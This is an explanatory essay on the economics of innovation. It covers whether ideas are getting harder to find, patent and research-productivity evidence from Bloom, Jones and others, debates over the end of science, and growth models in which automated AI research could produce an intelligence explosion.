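Patents offer one way to find out how thick the tail is. If each patent represents a new record in some product, the number of patents each year should be proportional to that year's draws divided by all draws so far. With a fat tail, each record is on average a fixed percentage improvement, so a constant flow of patents can sustain constant growth, whereas with a thin tail the percentage improvements shrink and steady growth requires more and more patents.

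US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers rose greatly. Kortum (1994) argued in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that a flat patent count and steady productivity growth together imply a fat tail. Domestic patenting had also been flat since 1952 in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, though not in Japan.

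The count has since risen sharply. In 2019, the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's theory, this rise would mean an eightfold increase in economic growth, which has not happened. Changes in patent law might explain some of the rise, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

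Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails and combination. But breakthrough patents were fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while growth in income per person stayed about the same. Neither theory easily explains that pattern. Even a perfect patent record would cover only the part of the distribution that researchers have already searched.

### Why past discoveries cannot reveal the far tail

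After K draws, the next draw has only about a one-in-K chance of beating the record. Any better technique lies in the part of the distribution above the record, from which nobody has yet drawn. Two distributions can be identical up to the present record, yet one might end just above it while the other might contain techniques a thousand times better.

Suppose each draw has a one in ten million chance of finding one of a group of revolutionary techniques. After a million draws, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody has found any of them. In that case, the record of discoveries would be exactly the same as if the techniques did not exist. Researchers would need about 30 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. By then, another group of techniques with a chance of one in a billion could still be undiscovered.

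A longer history of discovery doesn't solve this problem, because it extends the known part of the distribution but always leaves a part beyond it. Researchers also don't observe every draw, since failed attempts often go unrecorded. A run of small improvements can therefore be evidence that the next doubling of research will bring little, but it is poor evidence about what a millionfold increase would bring.

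Assuming that ideas are independent draws from one unchanging distribution makes extrapolation look easier than it is. Recipes that share ingredients probably have similar productivity, so their draws aren't independent, and Jones leaves that case for later work. Kortum suggests that successful research might also create general knowledge that improves the distribution. Jones answers that the distribution of all possible technologies can stay fixed even though people discover them in a certain order, with the telephone and the semiconductor before the smartphone. Either way, today's researchers can't sample techniques whose ingredients don't exist yet.

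We can know something about the far tail, because a physical law can rule out techniques that nobody has tried. Aghion and colleagues mention Carnot's theorem, which limits how much of a power plant's heat can become useful work. Engineers would know this limit from thermodynamics even if every power plant so far had been far below it.

### Whether science could be finished

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would reach its limit within decades. He had several separate reasons, according to Dickerson and Delbruck, two scientists who reviewed the book. He thought that chemistry and biology had few deep problems left. He saw no end to physics or mathematics, but he thought that physics experiments were becoming too expensive and the field's aims less clear, and that evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the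 mathematics that remained. He also expected prosperity to weaken people's desire to master nature, so they would lose interest in progress.

Dickerson objected that Stent contradicted himself by arguing that biology was doomed because its subject was finite and that physics was doomed because its subject was infinite. The two claims are consistent, but Stent's argument implies that ideas would run out only in biology. In physics, they would become too costly.

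Dickerson also compared modern science to the invention of farming. People domesticated most of their main plants and animals fairly early, and farming then changed little for almost ten thousand years. But it produced a surplus of food, which supported full-time craftsmen and eventually cities, writing and metalworking. An observer who counted only newly domesticated species would have missed this and thought that progress had ended. Farming ran out of easy discoveries but made other fields possible, though this took thousands of years.

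Stent's own field, molecular biology, had a similar history. He recalled that by the late 1960s its success had ended its early, romantic period, and the brain looked like the last exciting frontier in biology. A scientist interviewed in Web of Stories' *Scientific progress* agrees that biologists had solved the main problems in outline, but adds that routine work generates important new problems that nobody can foresee. Gene editing, for example, came from the study of odd repeated sequences in the DNA of bacteria.

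According to Salon (1996), the journalist John Horgan took up the theme in *The End of Science* after reading Stent. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, Horgan (1997) argues that scientists already have a broadly correct map of reality, which includes the big bang, quantum mechanics, evolution and the genetic code. Because the map is true, it won't need redrawing, and mostly details are left to fill in. He thinks some deep questions are still open, but that experiments can't answer them. A direct test of string theory, which holds that matter consists of tiny vibrating strings, would need a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around.

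Critics often tell Horgan that physicists also thought they were finished a hundred years ago, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Horgan replies that those physicists were still debating whether atoms existed. He adds that rapid progress has lasted only a few centuries, so assuming it will continue is no safer than assuming it will end. His answer is reasonable, but it shows only that science might be nearly complete, because no one can know that it is without knowing what remains to be discovered.

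In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) admits he is less confident in science's map of reality. Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success but disagree about what it implies about matter, space and time, so physics may be due for another revolution. In February 2026, however, he defended his original claim in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (Horgan, 2026) and doubted that AI would lead to genuine scientific breakthroughs. AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures later that year.

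Even if Horgan is right about fundamental science, useful invention could continue for a very long time. People can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they could build with them, just as a chess player can know all the rules without knowing the best move. Physicists had the main equations of quantum mechanics by the late 1920s, and the transistor, the laser and the silicon solar cell all came later.

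### Questions without end

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science can slow down without ever finishing. New answers bring new concepts, which let scientists ask questions they could not have asked before. But scientists study the most accessible phenomena first, and then need higher energies, lower temperatures or more sensitive instruments. Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries rises only with the logarithm of total research effort. The expected number of records in Jones's theorem grows in the same way. First-rate discoveries would keep arriving at a steady rate only if total effort grew exponentially. If yearly effort stayed constant, they would become rarer but never stop.

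Horgan accepts that answers raise new questions, but thinks the new ones mostly concern details or can't be answered by experiment. The disagreement is therefore about whether important, answerable questions keep appearing, which counting questions can't settle.

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that explanatory knowledge can grow without limit. Every explanation has gaps and errors, and correcting them reveals deeper problems, which people can solve in turn. He also argued that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature allow. If a physical change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, he reasoned, that would be a regularity in nature that a law would have to explain, so the laws of nature would forbid the change.

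This argument rules out a mysterious barrier between what is physically possible and what people could ever learn to do, but it does not show how much is physically possible or how much research it would take to achieve it. The right knowledge might be one recipe among 2^N. People could also keep correcting errors forever while the errors became too small to matter, as with the distribution that ends at 10.

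Mathematics is the clearest case of an inexhaustible subject. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have undecidable statements of its own, no matter how many times they repeat the process. For the same reason, an AI that runs a fixed program and never proves anything false cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

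Gödel showed that no fixed set of rules covers all of arithmetic, so mathematicians could always need new principles. This is a stronger result than the existence of endless truths, which simple sums such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on already demonstrate.

### From endless truths to endless improvement

An endless supply of truths does not guarantee an endless supply of useful ones. The digits of π never end, but about forty are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom. Hardly anyone could use the later digits to build anything better. The undecidable statements that Gödel constructed had no practical use either, although other new mathematics might.

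For a fixed purpose, usefulness often has a maximum. A vaccine cannot prevent more than all cases of a disease, and a thermal power plant's efficiency cannot exceed the Carnot limit. People could keep finding new designs for that purpose, but the added benefits would shrink towards zero. More generally, many physicists think a limited region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. If so, it can contain only finitely many distinguishable machines, and for any given purpose, at least one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

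Useful innovation could still be endless if people kept finding new purposes. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes this case in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. He compares fields of ideas to mines, because one can run out while people discover others, as they did with computing in the twentieth century. Crawford thinks people will have things to invent as long as they have unmet desires. History supports the claim that new fields open up, but some desires, such as traveling faster than light, may be impossible to satisfy.

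Innovation may be more likely to continue endlessly where people value novelty. If people value a new symphony or game partly because it is new, it doesn't have to be better than every earlier one, so the huge number of possible combinations matters directly. A civilisation could keep producing new works for longer than the stars will shine, even if its medicine and engineering had long since stopped improving.

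Superintelligence could overcome some obstacles to discovery. Aghion and colleagues mention the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that people must learn before they can add to a field. An AI that could absorb much more of what is already known might not face this burden. They also suggest that AI might make it easier to open up new product lines, so that ideas become easier to find overall. But they note that if ideas are getting harder to find because earlier researchers took the easiest ones, machines will face the same difficulty.

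## Historical measurement: are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists can estimate how much research past improvements took, though nobody can count the discoveries that remain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) made such estimates for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole, and found that research productivity had fallen steeply in almost every case. Their published article (2020) reaches the same conclusion. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and related evidence and describes a similar pattern across varied fields.

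Studying single products also tests Young's explanation for flat growth, which is that extra researchers spread out over a growing number of products. If Young is right, the number of researchers working on corn, for example, should stay roughly constant, and so should their productivity.

### How to count researchers

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. Companies usually report their research spending but not their number of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues estimate that number by dividing spending by the average income of college-educated men. If a company spends $10 million when that average is $100,000, it counts as having 100 researchers. This method avoids counting higher pay as more research effort. It also gives less skilled researchers less weight, if they earn less.

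The main calculation sets λ to 1, so it doesn't adjust for duplicated work, and any loss from duplication appears as lower research productivity.

### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year, which Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over those years, the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold, so the average researcher's contribution to it fell to an eighteenth of what it had been.

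The measured growth in semiconductor research effort depends on which research is counted. In 1970, 75 per cent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 per cent were. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each company's research spending that matches its share of semiconductor patents, effort rises 8-fold, while on their broadest measure it rises 26-fold. For Intel alone it rises 347-fold, mainly because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that narrow measures of effort can grow far faster than broad ones when a field is new.

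US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or about 5-fold counting research on protecting crops from pests and weeds. With crop protection included, research productivity rose for cotton but fell for the other three crops. Yields also depend on weather and on what farmers put into their fields, but an OECD report notes that broader measures of US farm technology have slowed too, and that changes in climate or pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

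In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage gains, because US life expectancy has risen in a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. For each disease, they multiply three numbers: the share of deaths it causes, the years of life a typical victim loses, and the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease.

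In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over 1 year. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder. Death rates also depend on things other than research, such as how many people smoke.

For companies, Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, employment and stock market value as signs of new ideas. When they measured growth by sales, research productivity fell 9-fold on average among the 469 listed companies they could follow over three decades, and rose in only 12 per cent of them. This is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because sales can grow for many reasons. Companies also tend to join the stock market while growing quickly and slow down as they mature, whatever happens to the supply of ideas.

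| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | Fell 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Fell 52-fold | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Fell 12-fold | 11 | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Rose by 1.3 per cent a year | – | −0.9 |
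| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | Fell 5-fold | 20 | – |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per trial | 1968–2011 | Fell 25-fold | 10 | – |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | Fell 9-fold | 6 | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | Fell 41-fold | 13 | 3.4 |

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they did not measure its progress as a percentage.

The results for chips and most crops are strong evidence against Young's explanation, since research effort on a single product rose many times over without a matching rise in growth. One version of the theory could still hold if all the extra research went into improving existing products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as productively as before. Bloom and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because nobody has explained why the number of people inventing new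 products would stay fixed as the population grew.

They also chose cases for which they could find data. They wanted to include artificial light, for example, but its price fell because of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add up all the relevant work. Fields that benefit most from discoveries made elsewhere may therefore be missing.

### The whole economy and the value of β

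For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP). They measure effort as investment in research, software, books, music and films, divided by the earnings of skilled workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Together, these changes amount to a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

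To obtain β, they start from the idea production function with λ set to 1. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate, and dividing again by L gives research productivity:

research productivity = δ / A^β

When technology rises by 1 per cent, research productivity therefore falls by about β per cent. So β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the rate at which technology grows:

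- For chips, 6.8 / 35 = 0.2.
- For the US economy, 5.3 / 1.56 = 3.4.

Research productivity fell at similar rates in the chip industry and the economy as a whole, but chips improved more than twenty times as fast. Bloom and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns are milder in the chip industry. Its research productivity fell quickly because it expanded its research so much.

A simpler method divides the growth rate of effort by the growth rate of technology. It follows from the long-run growth formula λn/β, and for the US economy it gives 4.3 / 1.56, or about 2.8. The two methods would agree if TFP growth had been steady. Erdil and colleagues caution that the simpler method suits only rough estimates and can mislead when effort and technology haven't both been growing exponentially, especially if λ is small.

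In an online appendix, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two other ways of adjusting for wages, which gave β values of 2.5 and 2.6. Most reasonable choices therefore put β for the US economy between 2.5 and 3.5.

These figures depend on λ. With λ at 3/4, research productivity falls by 4.1 per cent a year instead of 5.3, which implies a β of about 2.6. That is close to the 2.4 used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.29 either way. Effort and technology rose together throughout the period, so the data constrain this ratio much better than they constrain λ and β separately.

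### How far to trust a single number

The value of β also depends on the units used to measure technology. If each doubling of chip density made a chip only 7 per cent more useful, usefulness would have grown by about 3.5 per cent a year, compared with 35 per cent for density. Measured by usefulness, β would be about 2 instead of 0.2, and chips would look much more like the rest of the economy even though the research was the same.

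Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise another difficulty in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which is that choosing a different β for each industry and period can fit the data perfectly. So the calculation measures how far growth has fallen behind effort, but doesn't test whether a growing stock of knowledge is the cause.

The rate of decline has varied. Research productivity in the US economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, or about 5 per cent a year. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, it fell by a factor of only 1.7, or about 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate it would halve about every 28 years rather than every 13. The slower decline may not last, because the period includes the computer boom of the 1990s, when research productivity rose slightly.

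The economy-wide estimate also covers a narrow range, because technology growing at 1.56 per cent a year rose less than fourfold in 85 years. Chip density rose about 3-million-fold in half that time, which shows that mild diminishing returns can persist over a very wide range, at least when density is the measure. We cannot tell from either case what β would be for an economy with technology a thousand times better than today's.

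### Percentages or equal steps

Bloom and colleagues count ideas in units that each raise productivity by a fixed percentage. They say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth asks in a short commentary, *Should-Read*, why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

The question is more pressing if Philippon is right that US productivity rises by equal amounts, because economists then shouldn't count falling percentage growth as a failure of research.

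However, equal-sized improvements in technology have also become harder to achieve. Measuring progress in fixed amounts instead of percentages adds technology's own growth rate, about 1.56 points a year, back to the growth rate of research productivity. Research productivity would then fall by about 3.7 per cent a year instead of 5.3, and halve every 19 years instead of every 13. Additive growth therefore explains less than a third of the decline, and even straight-line progress took a rapidly growing research effort. The medical results, which already use fixed amounts, also show research productivity falling.

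### More patents, but no faster growth

Research affects growth in two steps: researchers produce ideas, and ideas raise output. Bloom and colleagues measure the combined result. Fort and colleagues measure each step separately, using patents as a proxy for ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records for the country's private-sector companies with employees, starting in 1977. Earlier studies often covered only manufacturers or listed companies, whose shares of patents have both fallen. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s.

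Among all companies with research spending data, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half by the 2010s, but they fell among listed companies. Citations and breakthrough patents per dollar ended higher in both groups, although breakthroughs surged around the early 1990s and then dropped sharply.

Fort and colleagues then estimated that when a company raised its own research spending by 10 per cent, it obtained about 2.5 per cent more patents in 1977–1981 and nearly 5 per cent more in 2012–2016 (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). The relationship may not be entirely causal, because spending and patents might both rise when a company has a good year. But that bias could explain the increase only if it had grown over time.

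They also checked whether the average company obtained fewer patents in later years than its research effort would predict. Only 2 of 18 versions of this test showed a clear long-run decline. One of the two was the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending.

The second step also held up. In the late 1970s, when a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that remained after Fort and colleagues allowed for each company's patents, size and age rose until the early 1990s, then declined steadily to about its 1977–1982 level. Part of the peak comes from a change in the data, since the census of finance companies began in 1992.

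Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find, and suggest that companies may benefit less than before from each other's ideas. Their evidence shows that companies have not become generally worse at turning money into patents, but not that β is zero. The elasticity describes what happens when one company does more research, so it is closer to λ than to β. Also, if β is between 0 and 1, the number of new ideas per researcher could rise even while percentage growth became harder to achieve.

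Their figures also imply that the average patent now adds less to growth. Research spending roughly tripled and patents per dollar rose by half, so the number of patents rose more than fourfold, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. A patent can still help its owner as much as ever if part of the gain comes from taking rivals' customers.

### Higher returns and faster obsolescence

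*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds something similar without using patents. It uses Census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a company's research raises its output. The extra output from an additional dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s.

They also point out that if research productivity had been falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but budgets grew. This argument is weaker than it looks, because companies care about profit, not growth rates. A 1 per cent better chip is worth far more in a market that has become a hundred times larger, so a company may be willing to pay ten times as much for the research. Bloom and colleagues explain the growth of chip research this way.

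Higher returns still need an explanation, since companies should keep adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. The required return covers the interest rate and the rate at which old research loses its commercial value. If interest is 5 per cent and research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, research must return 20 per cent. If the return then doubles to 40 per cent while interest falls to 2 per cent, research must be losing 38 per cent a year. Ando and colleagues estimate that this rate of loss has risen sharply because rivals do more research. Their example is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979. It faced more than 18 rivals, and Lotus took over the market in 1983.

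Knowledge can lose its commercial value without disappearing. When a better product replaces an old one, customers gain the difference. If products were replaced twice as often and each improvement were as large as before, progress would be twice as fast. Since measured growth has not sped up, faster replacement suggests that each improvement is smaller. In that case, companies can earn high returns on research while society gets less progress from each innovation.

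### What TFP and patents leave out

Estimates for China show how uncertain TFP can be. Erdil and colleagues compare two well-known sources for the years from 1978. In one, TFP grows by 3.6 per cent a year until 2004, a 2.5-fold increase. In the other, growth is near zero, mainly because the source assumes that China was already producing more in 1978. The data for the United States are much better, but TFP still falls in recessions, even though people still know how to make the same things.

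If US TFP growth came partly from better use of existing workers and machines, technology grew more slowly than TFP, and the true β is higher than 3. If statisticians have missed improvements in quality, such as free software or better medical care, technology grew faster and β is lower. But for β to fall from 3.4 to 1, technology would have to have grown about as fast as research effort, at roughly 4.3 per cent a year instead of 1.56, and statisticians would have to have missed almost two-thirds of that growth.

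Patents miss ideas that companies keep secret and ideas that no one can patent, such as most basic science. The number of patents also depends on the law and on how companies use them. For example, a company may file dozens of patents around one product to keep competitors away. Fort and colleagues reduce this problem by counting breakthrough patents and citations from other companies, but they still can't observe unpatented discoveries.

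Even good data may not show how much research matters. Erdil and colleagues tried to fit the idea production function to TFP and to progress in several kinds of software. Often, whichever measure of research effort they used, the model did not fit the data significantly better than one in which effort had no effect. Research surely has an effect, but the data are too noisy and the series too short to estimate it precisely.

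### Which causes would affect machine researchers

Falling research productivity could have several causes, and some of them are specific to humans.

One possible reason ideas are getting harder to find is the burden of knowledge, the ever-longer training that research requires. Bloom and colleagues cite 2009 work by Benjamin Jones (not their co-author Charles Jones), who found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams. Starting later reduces output fairly little on its own. An inventor who begins at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career. Larger teams could reduce output much more, because if a discovery needs four specialists instead of two, discoveries per person halve.

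An AI system would largely escape this burden. The material to learn would keep growing, but developers can train a system once and then run many copies, so each copy doesn't have to learn it separately. One system can also know several fields well, which reduces the need for teams of specialists.

Another cause is that a growing research workforce draws on less suitable people, since the most talented probably enter first. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who find that this kind of selection lowers average research productivity only while the share of people in research is growing. The use of wages in Bloom and colleagues' calculations should correct for this effect, but Erdil and colleagues note that the correction may be incomplete.

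Less able recruits are unlikely to explain most of the decline in research productivity. Suppose the research workforce grew 23-fold and every new recruit was half as productive as the original researchers. Average productivity would fall by a factor of 1.9. If the recruits were only a tenth as productive, it would fall by a factor of 7, but the measured decline was 41-fold. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so adding more of them wouldn't lower average ability.

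It is harder to judge whether AI would reduce duplicated research. Bloom and colleagues mention evidence in their appendix that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. AI systems could share failed results instantly, which people rarely do. But copies of the same system may tend to think of the same ideas. Companies that keep secrets from each other would also go on duplicating work, and companies would go on doing research mainly to defend their market position, whether their researchers were human or not.

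The remaining cause is that earlier researchers have already made the easiest improvements, and machines would inherit this problem in full.

In the idea production function, weaker recruits and duplication depend on the number of researchers, so they belong to λ. The burden of knowledge grows with technology, so it belongs to β, as does the loss of easy improvements. Machines could therefore have both a higher λ and a lower β than people. If human λ is 1/2, the US data imply a β of about 2, and people would need a research workforce 16 times as large to sustain each doubling of technology. Machines with the same β but a λ of 1 would need a workforce only 4 times as large. No study has yet measured how much of the historical decline comes from each cause, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

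### Why harder ideas need not bring stagnation

US research productivity fell 41-fold, but the economy kept growing because research effort rose 23-fold. The extra effort made up for only part of the fall, so total factor productivity (TFP) growth slowed. When ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more research effort, and progress slows unless effort rises fast enough to compensate.

If research effort stopped rising, growth that started at 1.5 per cent a year would halve in about 20 years, assuming a β of 3.4. But technology would plateau only if research effort shrank or technology had an upper limit.

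Keeping growth constant is much more demanding. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to do so. At that rate, it would need about 200 times today's effort after a century and more than 10^23 times after a thousand years. Well over one worker in 200 already does research, so even turning the whole workforce into researchers would not produce a 200-fold increase. Machines might provide that much, but the thousand-year increase would depend on how much energy and computing power a civilisation could ever obtain.

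## Models of self-reinforcing research: when automation makes growth explode

Machines that do research could also improve such machines. Irving J. Good based the idea of an "intelligence explosion" on this possibility. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) dates the passage to 1965, though other writers cite it as 1966.

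I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but his argument leaves out how large each improvement is. If the first redesign added 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, even an endless series would add no more than 20 points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox. Photocopiers therefore helped to improve photocopiers, but so slightly that the effect died out almost at once.

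### The condition for an explosion

Economists and AI researchers have turned Good's argument into algebra by letting A, the level of technology, stand for the efficiency of AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. With AI doing all the research, research labour is computing capacity C multiplied by efficiency:

L = CA

Putting this into the idea production function gives:

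dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Suppose C is fixed. Better software means more AI researchers, which raises growth through λ, but it also makes further gains harder to find, which lowers growth through β. If λ is greater than β, growth keeps speeding up and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. If β is greater, growth slows.

The returns to research, r, is the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion with fixed compute requires r above 1, because each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce, which produces more than one further doubling of software.

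The table assumes that λ is 1 and that technology grows by 10 per cent a year at the moment machines take over research.

| β | r | Computing capacity | Length of first three doublings, in years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | Fixed | 15, 60, 240 | No ceiling, but growth tends to zero |
| 3 | 1/3 | Grows by 20 per cent a year | 6.9 each | Grows by 10 per cent a year |
| 1 | 1 | Fixed | 6.9 each | Grows by 10 per cent a year |
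| 0.5 | 2 | Fixed | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | Infinite at year 20 |

In the first row, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would take eight times as long, so self-improvement reduces the slowdown but can't stop it. The machines would still remove the limit that a shrinking population imposes, as long as someone or something kept them running.

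In the second row, computing capacity grows at a constant rate c. Because g is proportional to C/A² when λ is 1 and β is 3, growth is steady only if C and A² rise at the same rate, so technology grows at c/2. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues. If that continued, and if A stood for technology in general, technology would eventually double every 14 months but would not explode in the mathematical sense. If the stock of computers stopped growing, progress would slow as in the first row.

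### Why software might be different

For the US economy, r is only about 0.3, but for AI software it could be above 1. The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, which works when both grow steadily. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional reasoning that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, automating research should lead to explosive growth.

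The computation needed to train an AI model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so training efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If research effort doubled each year over the same period, r would be 1.6; if it tripled, 1; and if it quadrupled, 0.8. The value of r therefore depends on estimates of research effort, which are poor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that, across several kinds of software, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled efficiency, but gives only a roughly even chance that automated software research would keep accelerating.

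The number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run, but the threefold figure measures training efficiency. According to a footnote in the same paper, a fourfold gain in training efficiency corresponds to a twofold gain in running efficiency, at least when developers use it to make models smaller. That would cut an r of 1.6 to 0.8. Prices suggest faster gains in running efficiency. The cost of running a model of a given standard fell about 500-fold in under three years from late 2022, though some of that fall may reflect cheaper hardware or competition.

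β may be lower for software than for the whole economy. Economy-wide productivity averages over activities such as building and nursing, where each improvement spreads slowly and affects only part of output. Software for AI is also a young field and may be far from its limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates very roughly that training today's kind of language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood. If developers could close that gap, efficiency would double about 17 times, and the best possible software might be far more efficient than a brain.

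But r may not stay above 1 through all those doublings. β would rise as software approached its limits. λ could fall as more copies of an AI worked at once, because some research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI considers it implausible that developers could keep dividing research among ever more AI workers. Suppose β is 0.6 and λ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as the workforce grows. Then r falls from 1.3 to 0.8, and growth that had been accelerating would start to slow.

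Greater efficiency is also different from greater intelligence. Ord suggests calling this kind of growth a "labour explosion", because it produces more AI researchers of the same ability. The model is too cautious in that AI systems could also look for ways to become more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that worked better. But it may also be too optimistic. Even a million-fold increase in efficiency might leave AI poor at work that nobody can reliably grade, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

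### Chips and money

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops in one model. In the technological loop, AI improves software and hardware, such as chips, and both improvements make AI better. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computers and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

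Whether they are strong enough depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI performs the same share in every sector, Davidson and colleagues find that 13 per cent is enough.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose labour earns 60 per cent of income, AI performs a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, and r is 5 for hardware, 1.2 for software and 0.32 for the rest of technology. Suppose also that the number of AI workers then rises by 1 per cent.

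- Research labour in every field rises by f per cent, so hardware improves by 5f per cent and software by 1.2f per cent. Together they increase the number of AI workers by 6.2f per cent.
- Output rises by 0.6f per cent because more work gets done, and by 0.32f per cent because technology improves. Once the economy has reinvested in machines and buildings, the total rise is 0.92f/0.6, or about 1.5f per cent, which pays for 1.5f per cent more chips.

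The original 1 per cent thus leads to a further 7.7f per cent. Growth explodes if this is more than 1 per cent, which requires f to be above 13 per cent.

Hardware research accounts for 5 of the 7.7, so the result depends heavily on the historical β of 0.2 for chips. If β for hardware were 2, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31 per cent. In this simplified version, automating a task in hardware research matters five times as much as automating one in producing final goods, while Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. Chip density is a more suitable measure here than it would be for the usefulness of an office computer, because AI systems run on raw computation. Still, nobody knows whether chips can keep improving at the historical rate.

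Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. If each unit of extra growth leads to another half unit, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or 2 units. If it leads to another nine-tenths of a unit, the total is 10. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Just above the threshold, output might take many decades to approach infinity. But in the working paper's simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the singularity arrives within six years. Both this result and the 13 per cent figure assume that the tasks left to people don't hold back the rest. If they did, growth would trail off unless AI took over new tasks fast enough.

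### Growth from accumulating machines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in September 2023 that growth could also explode with an r well below 1 if machines replaced workers throughout the economy. A country can't quickly produce more workers, but it can invest its output in more machines, and AI would let those machines supply labour.

Suppose that, with technology fixed, a 1 per cent increase in all the inputs that investment can buy raises output by α per cent. The same increase also expands research, which raises technology by r per cent, so output rises by α + r per cent in total. If this total is more than 1 per cent, investment can increase the inputs by a larger percentage next time, and growth accelerates.

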